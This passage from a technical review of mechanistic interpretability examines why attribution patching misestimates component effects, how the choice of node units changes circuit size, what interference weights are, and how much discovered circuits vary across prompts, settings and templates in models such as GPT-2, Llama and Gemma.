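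AtP* also addresses this problem by recalculating every score several times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values. If the blocked layer carries −1.0 of the indirect effect in the example, the score rises from 0.05 to 1.05 and the node becomes visible. The averaged score no longer estimates the node's total effect, but Kramár and colleagues use it only to decide which nodes to patch. The procedure needs an extra backward pass for every layer.

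They highlight three MLP nodes that this procedure recovered. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain why the original method missed it.

### Errors that grow on the way to the output

A gradient score approximates everything that happens between a node and the answer. If a signal passes through ten nonlinear steps and each approximation is 5% too high, the result is 63% too high. We therefore expect estimates to get worse in deeper models.

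Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching (AtP) and RelP with real patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts. Each cell gives the correlation with the real effects, first for AtP and then for RelP, where 1 means perfect linear agreement and 0 means none:

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
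| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

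RelP did better than plain attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Its advantage was usually largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, while attribution patching was accurate for attention outputs in most of the smaller models. In all three model families with more than one size, attribution patching was less accurate in the largest model than in the smallest for every type of component. The larger models differ in width as well as depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

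RelP also did much worse in Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. Its scores there had correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 with the real effects, so they account for only about 30% to 40% of the variation in those effects. The near-perfect results for GPT-2 are therefore weak evidence about larger models. The version of RelP in this test let attention weights vary, unlike the version Arora and colleagues used for their circuits in Llama.

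Better scores don't always lead to better circuits, either. Arora and colleagues compared methods on five tasks in Llama 3.1, using whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes. On average, RelP and plain EAP were both 0.08 away from perfect faithfulness, while EAP-IG was 0.10 away.

### Where the error comes from

Nanda suggested that normalisation largely caused the poor estimates in the residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this with three versions of GPT-2 small: the original, one fine-tuned to work without normalisation, and one fine-tuned with normalisation kept. Attribution patching gave very similar results in all three, so removing normalisation did not make it noticeably more accurate.

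This complicates the explanation for RelP's success. In GPT-2, RelP differed from the plain gradient only in its rules for normalisation and for MLP gates, so if normalisation isn't the main problem, much of the improvement may come from the gate rule. But holding an operation constant in the gradient is different from removing it from the model, and the published comparison doesn't test the two rules separately.

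In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of attribution patching's error to the part of the network after the patched component. The method uses a gradient, which assumes that the output changes along a straight line, so Zhang and Wang measured how sharply the output curves. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation of 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the component's curvature alone gave errors of more than 750%, worse than making no correction.

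Their own correction adds the next term in the approximation:

effect ≈ *g* · δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ.

Here δ is the change in the activation, *g* is the gradient, and *H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes. If *M* = *x*² and *x* goes from 1 to 2, *M* increases by 3. The estimate from the gradient is 2, and the second term adds the missing 1.

The original score also can't be trusted when the second term is about as large as the first, or larger. In the attention example, the gradient predicts a change of −0.02 and the second term adds −0.08, which is four times as large. But the corrected estimate is still only −0.10, while the true change is −0.88. For changes this large, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into smaller steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B.

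Attribution patching makes systematic errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in an example with GPT-2. The scores for the same components were also wrong on other prompts, so averaging over more prompts would not remove the error. A component with a consistently inflated score could look like a dependable part of the pathway.

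On a single prompt, the attribution errors of many components also tend to have the same sign, which can make the reasoning look distributed. For example, if 10,000 neurons have no effect but the method assigns each one an extra 0.001, together they seem to add 10 to the logit gap.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang estimate this shared error by patching a small sample of components, then shift all the remaining scores by the sample's median error. For MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same compute to check the highest-scoring neurons. For average effects over many prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts worked better still, reducing the error by 75% to 79% on a task of completing factual statements. These results concern the effects of individual components, so they don't guarantee that the resulting circuit will be faithful.

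### One contribution split across many coordinates

Even exact attribution scores can look spread out if the nodes are poor units of analysis. For an MLP, researchers can use either the neurons or the entries of the summed output vector as nodes.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and output weights (0.6, −0.5, 0.4, 0.5), so it adds (1.2, −1.0, 0.8, 1.0) to the output. If the gradient of the logit gap at the output is (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the four coordinates score 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25, and the neuron scores their sum, 1.0. The same effect can therefore be correctly described as one important node or four less important ones. In a real model, each output coordinate also mixes contributions from thousands of other neurons.

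The model applies its activation function to each neuron separately, so rotating the axes before this step would change what the MLP computes. This can lead training to align useful distinctions with individual neurons. The model applies no comparable function to individual output coordinates, so we could rotate them, reverse the rotation in the matrices that take them as input, and the model could still perform the same computation. The output coordinates are therefore largely arbitrary as units of explanation.

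Arora and colleagues tested how much this choice matters with four subject-verb agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. In each, the model has to choose a verb with the right grammatical number:

- "The parents" → "are"
- "The athlete that the managers" → "like"
- "The athlete that the managers like" → "does"
- "The secretaries near the cars" → "have"

Each corrupted prompt switches the relevant noun between singular and plural, for example from "parents" to "parent". For each task, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to find circuits and 40 others to test them, replacing the activations of excluded nodes with averages.

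With integrated gradients, circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs, even though each layer of this model has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. The neurons' scores were more uneven, with more extreme values, so a few neurons reached the same total effect. The highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model. Someone using the output coordinates might have concluded that the model computes the verb's number almost entirely in its last layers.

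With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe an activation using a few active features. Using RelP instead closed this gap. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten. The model was the same throughout, so the change in circuit size came entirely from which nodes were used and how they were scored.

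When the researchers removed the matched prompts and scored each neuron relative to zero, neuron activations again gave considerably smaller circuits, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. Replacing excluded activations with zeros instead of averages led to the same conclusions. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits built from activations were again about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs, and the advantage was similar in Gemma 2 9B.

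This helps explain why researchers thought neurons produced diffuse circuits. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, following an earlier study of Pythia-70M, report that about 100 learned features accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement tasks, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons used MLP outputs as their "neurons", so that poor choice of axes probably explains part of the difference.

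Learned features and neurons may also be more similar than they seem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines 13 open transcoders and finds many features that closely match a single neuron in what activates them and what they output. In late layers, these features make up more than half of all feature activations.

For the state capitals task, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions like the one about Dallas and picked out the "say a capital" neuron with the highest score. Changing only this neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. Although the Dallas map has 257 neurons, a single neuron can evidently have far more influence than its share.

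Subject-verb agreement is a much easier test than reasoning. The sentences follow fixed templates, the answer is one token, and the clean and corrupted prompts differ in a single grammatical property. The researchers also traced only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept running when they removed all the other MLP neurons. The 200 neurons are therefore enough to preserve what the MLPs contribute, but they don't fully explain how the model handles agreement.

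### Scores added up over token positions

Most automatic methods give an edge a single score for the whole prompt by adding its scores at every token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this can cause. An edge that scores +100 at one token and −100 at another totals zero, so the map omits it even though it matters greatly at both tokens. And an edge that scores 1 at each of five tokens ranks above an edge that scores 3 at the one token where it is needed, so the map fills with minor edges.

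They measured both effects on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. To detect cancellation, they ranked the edges with and without first taking the absolute value of the score at each token. This changed about 17% of the edges in the top 1%, while using the same ranking method on a different set of prompts changed only about 4%. The figures were almost the same when they compared ranking by the sum over tokens with ranking by the largest score at any token. Both differences are therefore much larger than the usual variation between samples of prompts.

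Position-aware edge attribution patching treats the same edge at different tokens as separate edges. It also adds edges between tokens, so that a map can show which earlier token a head drew on. Like AtP*, it calculates a head's altered output exactly, then uses the gradient for the rest of the model.

On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the new circuits were as faithful as the old ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because the older method has to include an edge at every token even if only one matters, which is also why its map was misleading. The new method also gave smaller circuits for name completion in GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, and for a test of gender bias in Llama.

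Averaging over prompts is harder when they have different lengths, since the fifth token may be a verb in one sentence and a name in another. Haklay and colleagues solved this by dividing each prompt into labelled spans, so that "War" and "Black Plague" can both be the subject even though one is longer. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose and apply the labels. When Claude worked from the text alone, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and small circuits were less faithful. When the researchers also marked the tokens the studied model was most sensitive to, Claude separated the first two digits from the last two, as human researchers had done. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels.

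The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt. This works for sentences with a common structure, but would be difficult to apply to a model's free-form reasoning.

### Real links with no useful role

Some clutter would remain even if every score were exact. A model has to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. A useful link between two concepts can therefore create accidental links between others. Researchers at Anthropic call these links *interference weights* when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

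In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied these weights in a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 numbers. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and calculated the strength of every direct link between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million links.

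The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the final token "E" follows "IN". But the strongest direct link from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The link is real and large, but it makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. A map that ranked links by strength would put this link first.

Turner and colleagues use two measures to identify such links. *Effectiveness* estimates how much a link changes the model's output probabilities. If *a* lists the amounts that the link adds to each logit, and *p* the output probabilities, then

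effectiveness = ½ · average of Var_*p*(*a*),

where the variance gives each token a weight equal to its probability, and the average covers many passages of text. Suppose a link adds 2 to one token's logit. If the token has a probability of 0.3, the formula gives ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 × 2² = 0.42. If the probability is 0.0001, it gives only 0.0002. The link to "utions" is ineffective for this reason: other parts of the model have already made the token very unlikely.

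*Helpfulness* is the average increase in the model's prediction error when the researchers remove the link. A negative value means the model does better without it. This is the more direct measure of whether a link is useful, but it takes far more computation.

Sorting the links from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and raised "E" to second place, behind "T". The method worked less well for a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages. Its strongest links were to Arabic characters, and sorting by effectiveness moved these down but left other harmful links mixed in with helpful ones. Strength was a better guide for a feature for Chinese text, whose strongest links were sensible and helpful.

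In a sample of 1,111 links, all of the most effective ones were helpful, but only some of the moderately effective ones were. Removing the least effective 70% of links increased the model's prediction error by only about 0.01 nats (the standard unit for this error), compared with a training error of about 3.3 nats. Removing 85% increased it by 0.07 nats.

Even so, the remaining 30% amounts to about 99 million links in a model with 2.9 million parameters. These links aren't mostly interference either. In another random sample, almost half of all links were helpful on average. Many help very little, but keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would still require about 8 million links, and keeping 99% about 45 million. Turner and colleagues suspect that the units are again part of the problem. For example, the units treat every token separately, while the model may work with groups such as languages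 or parts of speech. Nobody has yet found a set of units that makes this small model sparse.

Attribution graphs avoid some interference because each graph covers a single prompt and omits links between features that aren't active together on it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many links went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. But a useless link between two active features will still appear in a graph, and the measures that identify such links in a tiny model would take too much computation to apply throughout a large one.

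### How far the spread has shrunk

Better methods have made maps of the same models much smaller, so a large map is weak evidence that a model distributes its reasoning. The clearest demonstrations come from subject-verb agreement and a few other tasks with a known structure. Even on these tasks, a short list of neurons can form a complicated pathway. When Arora and colleagues traced the links among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for agreement, they needed about 100,000 links to reach 80% faithfulness. They also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

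For multi-step reasoning, there is less evidence. Arora and colleagues tested their Dallas neurons by changing the activations of selected groups, but did not report faithfulness or completeness for the circuit as a whole. So we don't know how many of the 257 neurons the model needs for its answer, or how many other neurons it needs that the circuit leaves out.

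## Does the same method find the same pathway twice?

One way to check a traced pathway is to trace it again with new prompts for the same task. Researchers seldom do this and usually publish a circuit from one dataset and one choice of settings, so readers can't tell which of its edges would reappear. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and that researchers should report how much it would vary if they repeated the work.

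An edge's score depends on the prompt. If *S*(*e*, *x*) is the score of edge *e* on prompt *x*, paired with its corrupted version, then a circuit for a whole task should reflect the average score over every prompt that calls for the behaviour. Researchers have only *n* prompts, so they calculate

*Ŝ*(*e*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *S*(*e*, *x*ᵢ), for *i* = 1 to *n*,

and keep the edges with the highest averages. A different set of prompts would give slightly different averages. The selection step then turns these small differences into larger ones, because an edge is either in the circuit or out of it.

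### Measuring the overlap between two circuits

Suppose two runs of the same method give these edges:

- first run: input → X, X → output, input → W, W → output
- second run: input → X, X → output, input → Y, Y → output

The circuits share two edges, and six different edges appear in at least one of them, so their Jaccard index is 2/6 = 0.33. They share half of their edges, but the index is lower because its denominator includes the unshared edges of both circuits. Two circuits of equal size with an index of *J* share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their edges, so an index of 0.56 means that they share 72%, and an index of 0.79 means 88%. Two random circuits that each contain 5% of a model's edges would have an index of about 0.03.

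The index also falls when the circuits differ in size. If a 28-edge circuit contains every edge of a 16-edge circuit, the index is still only 16/28 = 0.57. Every edge counts equally, so losing the most important edge lowers the index as much as losing the least important one.

### Why edges near the cut-off change places

Méloux and colleagues first calculated exact patching scores in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, for the name-completion task and a task where the model must give a war an end year later than its start year. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. These scores don't use a gradient approximation, so the variation comes from how the model responds to different prompts. EAP does use one, and its standard deviation was often larger than the mean, which suggests that the approximation adds variation.

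Averaging over prompts reduces both kinds of variation. If *CV* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, the typical error in the average, as a share of the mean, is

*CV* / √*n*.

With 100 prompts, this is 5% for a *CV* of 0.5 and 15% for a *CV* of 1.5. An edge with twice the score it needs to enter the circuit is therefore likely to enter it in both cases. But a model has tens of thousands of edges, and many have similar scores. If two edges have true averages of 1.00 and 0.98, and each estimate has an independent error of 15%, the estimates will be in the wrong order about 46% of the time. If the cut-off falls between them, which one enters the circuit is close to random.

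We would therefore expect a stable core of strong edges, with weaker edges appearing in only some runs. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may hide such a core, because the Jaccard index weights all edges equally.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues used a bootstrap to see how much whole circuits vary. They made 100 new datasets, each the same size as the original, by drawing prompts from it at random and allowing repeats, so each left out about 37% of the original prompts. They then ran the whole discovery process, with EAP-IG, on each dataset. They also ran two further tests, one with fresh datasets generated for the same task and one with paraphrased prompts.

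They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of that Llama model that Meta trained to follow instructions. The tasks were name completion, later years and subject-verb agreement. They also recorded the *circuit error*, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. The averages were:

| Test | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
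| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

It is surprising that the bootstrap gave the least overlap, since it only reshuffles one set of prompts. In theory, bootstrap samples should vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size, so the two tests probably differed in something else too. The results for individual models and tasks point the same way:

| Task | Model | Index, bootstrap | Index, fresh | Error, bootstrap | Error, fresh |
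|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later years | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Later years | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Name completion | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Name completion | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Name completion | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
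| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

For name completion in Llama, the bootstrap circuits' output differed from the model's on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from fresh datasets. A change of sample alone is unlikely to produce such a large gap.

The low error for paraphrased prompts is also misleading, because it excludes the subject-verb task. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase those prompts, which are very simple, and Llama's circuits had by far their highest errors on that task in the fresh datasets. Without that task, the average error for fresh datasets would be 0.16, almost the same as for paraphrases, and the average bootstrap index would fall to 0.43.

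High overlap doesn't show that a circuit is right. Llama's circuits for agreement were among the more stable in the bootstrap, but their output differed from the model's on at least three quarters of prompts. GPT-2 got a perfect score on the same task because its circuit had only one edge in nearly all the settings that Méloux and colleagues tried.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. That one-edge circuit is the only one in the table that meets this standard.

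### Changing the settings

Researchers must also choose how to score edges, how to combine scores from different prompts, and which replacement values to use. Méloux and colleagues compared four ways of scoring: plain EAP, two versions of EAP-IG (one blends the prompts, the other the activations), and the average of the gradients at the two ends of the path. For each task, they tried seven combinations of settings and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven circuits.

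For later years in Llama Instruct, the most typical circuit had 28 edges and came from EAP-IG with blended prompts, summed scores and average activations as replacement values. Taking the replacement values from corrupted prompts instead produced a circuit whose overlap index with the typical one was 0.57. When the scores were also combined by median rather than by sum, the index fell to 0.086, and Méloux and colleagues describe the resulting circuit as almost disjoint from the typical one.

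The circuit sizes make the first of these changes look less serious. The second circuit had 16 edges, and an index of 0.57 is only possible if all 16 were among the original 28, so the circuit had shrunk without gaining any new edges. The third circuit was substantially different, since only three of its ten edges were in the original.

The circuits differed, but their errors were nearly the same. On name completion in the same model, five settings that took their replacement values from corrupted prompts produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges. Some of these circuits had almost nothing in common, yet all five had an error of 0.69. They disagree with the model on most prompts, so they seem more likely to have been too small to do much than to be different circuits that work equally well. If so, the error mainly reflects the removal of everything else. Because these circuits mostly fail, their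 instability is weak evidence about how stable working circuits would be.

In another test, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the input by adding random noise to the token vectors of GPT-2 small, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between them varied most at a strength of about 0.2. Weak noise tests which parts respond to a slight disturbance, while strong noise tests which parts matter when most of the input's information is gone, so there is no reason to expect the same circuit from both. But a circuit that appears at only one strength is a poor candidate for the general mechanism.

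### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues separated the effect of sampling from the effect of wording. They compared their conductance-based method, CEAP, with EAP-IG in four models, the largest of which was Pythia-2.8B. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and found a circuit from each sample. They then averaged the Jaccard index over the six pairs of circuits, for a range of circuit sizes. They also separated prompts by template, a sentence pattern with slots such as "The [noun] next to the [noun]".

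CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's, or more. They also reproduced the model's behaviour about as well, so the overlap doesn't come from choosing the same irrelevant edges every time. Both methods used the same model and prompts, so at least some of EAP-IG's instability must come from how it calculates its scores.

Better scores did not remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts, which came from many templates. They made the circuits large enough to come within 20% of perfect faithfulness on average. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the name-completion task.

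One pair of prompts shows what this can mean in practice:

- "The senators like to watch television shows and"
- "The teachers the parent"

The circuits for these prompts had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126. Wu and colleagues measured how much more probability the model gave to the right verb forms than to the wrong ones. On the second prompt, this difference was 0.12 in the full model and 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit. With the first prompt's circuit it was −0.22, so the model favoured the wrong forms. The reverse swap did much less harm, lowering the difference on the first prompt from 0.35 in the full model to 0.26. A circuit can therefore sometimes replace another that shares few of its edges, but we can't predict when from overlap alone.

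The two prompts may require different circuits, even though both tasks are called subject-verb agreement. In the first, the noun that determines the verb is the second word, so attention heads have to carry information about it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the verb. In the second, the noun that determines the verb is the last word, so the information is already there.

### Why paraphrasing looks mild in one study and drastic in the other

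Wu and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues as evidence that rewording prompts can change a circuit dramatically. But Méloux and colleagues found an average index of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found between groups of templates.

Much of the conflict probably comes from averaging. Suppose a task has two templates, and edge P scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while edge Q does the opposite. A circuit from a single prompt contains either P or Q, so circuits from different templates have an overlap of 0. In a dataset with equal numbers of each template, P and Q both average 0.5, and both enter the circuit. Another dataset with the same mixture gives the same circuit, for an overlap of 1. Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from whole datasets.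 If paraphrasing left the mixture of sentence patterns roughly unchanged, the circuits Méloux and colleagues found could look stable even though the model treats each pattern differently.

The tasks also differed. Wu and colleagues found their clearest split on subject-verb agreement, the task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. A paraphrase may also keep the important words in the same order, whereas the agreement templates vary the position of the noun that determines the verb's form.

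A circuit found from mixed prompts can therefore be stable even if the model never uses all of it on any single prompt, as in the example, where no prompt needs both P and Q.

### Is there a complete circuit for a task?

People can phrase a task in more ways than anyone can test, so Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, and that researchers who adjust a known circuit can't be sure how the model will behave on a new template. They see the use of several procedures for the same task as a flaw in current models, which in their view have failed to find the shortest description of the problem. A person can solve all the name-completion prompts with one procedure, by listing the names and crossing out the repeated one.

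The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, because a task could have countless templates without having countless circuits. The agreement dataset had 15 pairs of templates, but the circuits for GPT-2 small formed only two clearly separate groups. If the circuits for new templates usually fell into existing groups, a short list of circuits could cover most of a task. Wu and colleagues don't test this, though they suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. They add that no one yet has a principled way to tell which prompts those are.

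They also tested whether sparser models would merge their circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* had shown that forcing most of a model's weights to zero during training makes its circuits smaller, and one possible reason was that the model no longer had room for a separate circuit for each template. Wu and colleagues took models from that work and gave them two Python tasks. In one, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The other tested whether the model expected a colon and a new line, which should follow "else" but not "elif". For circuits with about 5% of all edges, the average overlap between templates was:

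| Model | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Of the sparse models, the one with 3.7 million nonzero weights comes closest to the ordinary model in how well it predicts text, and its circuits overlapped no more than the ordinary model's. Sparse models with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the smallest models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything. None of these overlap values is close to zero, and chance would give about 0.03, so not every model and task shows the near-total split found in GPT-2 small.

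Researchers can also trace a separate circuit for each prompt instead of one for the whole task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) does this with ACC++, which needs one forward pass and no patching or replacement model. ACC++ looks for the components that cause each attention head to attend where it does, and for the signals that pass between them. On the name-completion task, the single-prompt circuits formed well-defined clusters. The heads received different signals in each cluster, corresponding to different ways of identifying the right name.

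Franco and colleagues compared name completion in four languages and found that the model often reused the same components but sent language-specific signals between them. A Jaccard index would count a reused edge as a match regardless of the information it carried, so edge overlap can overstate the similarity between two computations. It can also understate the similarity when different edges perform the same function, as Makou and colleagues found.

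Prompt-specific circuits avoid mixing different routes, but each explains less. To draw conclusions about a new prompt, researchers first have to know which cluster it belongs to.

### Keeping only the edges that recur

If some edges appear by chance, one remedy is to repeat the analysis and keep only the edges that recur. Nikankin and colleagues did this for the 2025 shared task on circuit discovery. They calculated EAP-IG scores on ten bootstrap samples and found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small, on name completion, had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others, as did 6.5% of edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. Whether these edges seemed to help the answer or work against it depended on which prompts were in the sample.

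To filter out unstable edges, Nikankin and colleagues calculated an interval for each edge,

*μ* ± 1.96 · *σ* / √*τ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's score over *τ* bootstrap samples. They kept the edge only if the whole interval was above or below a set threshold.

This filter is more lenient than it looks. Each bootstrap score is already an average over a full dataset, so *σ* measures the uncertainty in that average. Dividing by √*τ* makes the interval about three times too narrow when *τ* is 10. For example, an edge with a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.030 gets an interval from 0.001 to 0.039 and passes a threshold of zero. Without the division, the interval would run from −0.039 to 0.079, and the edge would fail.

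Even so, the filter had large effects, which differed between the shared task's two measures. The first is higher when a circuit produces the right answer more strongly. On validation data, the filter improved this measure in all six combinations of model and task, for example from 2.93 to 3.19 for name completion in GPT-2 small. The second is the average distance from perfect faithfulness, which the filter made worse in four of the six. For name completion in Qwen-2.5, the distance grew from 0.025 to 0.285. Some of the discarded edges were evidently part of how the model behaves. An edge that helps on one template and hurts on another would have an unstable sign in a mixed dataset, so the filter would remove it for both templates.

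Nikankin and colleagues measured how well the filtered circuits performed, but not whether filtering made circuits from different datasets overlap more, so we don't know how much stability the filter adds.

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, applies the same idea to attribution graphs, but varies the pruning settings and not the prompts. The method builds one graph for one prompt and prunes it in several ways. An edge's stability score is the share of these pruned graphs that contain it:

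*s*(*e*) = (number of pruned graphs that contain *e*) / (number of pruned graphs).

Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Parekh labels edges with scores of at least 0.5 but below 1 as "contingent" and the rest as "noise".

If each pruning setting is simply stricter than the last, the edges that survive all of them are the ones that survive the strictest, and the other settings add no information. Parekh therefore combined strict limits on nodes with loose limits on edges, and the reverse. Nine such combinations, applied to the same Gemma 2 2B graph, produced pruned graphs with an average Jaccard index of only 0.33, so pruning thresholds alone can change most of a published diagram.

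The core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least one setting, but Parekh reports that it kept a comparable share of the graph's influence. That test is fairly easy to pass, because an equal number of random edges did at least as well on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts. Patching gives better evidence. On 20 prompts, Parekh copied activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. Patching the core nodes produced 57% of the shift from patching every surviving node, while patching the same number of random nodes produced 20%.

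The core therefore matters, but it leaves out 43% of the effect. Calling the rarest edges "noise" is also risky, because an edge can be pruned under most settings due to its small influence. Across a set of 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had on average about 70 times the influence of edges that survived only one. If a model's computation is spread over hundreds of weak edges, this method would discard them as noise. In a smaller test with three settings, the correlation between an edge's stability and the approximate effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

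The method also works on a single prompt, so an edge in the core may still disappear when the wording changes.

### When the instability belongs to the model

Wu and colleagues found that circuits for different prompts from the same template were highly similar in most cases. If random error in the scores were the main cause of the split between templates, circuits within each template should have differed more too, so the split probably reflects a real difference in how the model handles the prompts. But attribution methods also make systematic errors, which could differ between templates and produce a split. Exact patching of prompts from both groups would be a stronger test than the CEAP scores Wu and colleagues used.

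Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats instability as information about the model. Sun reasons that a model that has learned a general procedure should use the same circuit for every version of a problem, whereas a model that needs a new circuit for each input length will eventually get an input too long for any of them.

Sun avoids choosing a cut-off by keeping a score for every edge, then comparing two versions of a task by the rank correlation between their scores. A weak edge that narrowly misses a cut-off can't change this measure much. Sun applied it to addition in Gemma 2 2B, with numbers of one to eight digits, which makes 64 combinations of lengths. When Sun linked combinations with a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed roughly five families:

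- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has one digit

At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations belonged to one family, so they seem to share some common machinery.

The order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum, so a model with a general method of addition should not need separate circuits for problems where the first number is longer and problems where the second is. Gemma's accuracy matched this split. It was usually higher when the first number was longer, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points over the same lengths in reverse order. Random error in the scores would not group problems in a way that matches the model's mistakes. However, prompts with different numbers of digits also have different lengths, which could affect the attribution method as well as the model.

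Low overlap between two circuits is a warning sign only if the two sets of prompts call for the same procedure, and a researcher has to decide whether they do before looking at the circuits. Sun gave phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, logical expressions with and without parentheses. When an expression contains only "not", parentheses don't change its value, but the model used significantly different circuits for the two forms, and adding parentheses reduced its accuracy by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change its value. The model again used different circuits, but its accuracy held up much better.

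Sun's last experiment comes closest to the resampling tests. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judged sports statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", which is false because Cazorla plays soccer. Sun divided the questions into five groups at random, so any difference between the groups' scores was sampling variation. Asking the models to reason step by step made the scores significantly more consistent between groups and the answers more accurate. How a model works through a question can therefore affect how reproducible its circuit is, even with the same attribution method. But the reasoning itself may not have become more consistent, because a model that has already written out its reasoning may have a much simpler task left when it produces the answer.

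## How do noise and test choices change a faithfulness score?

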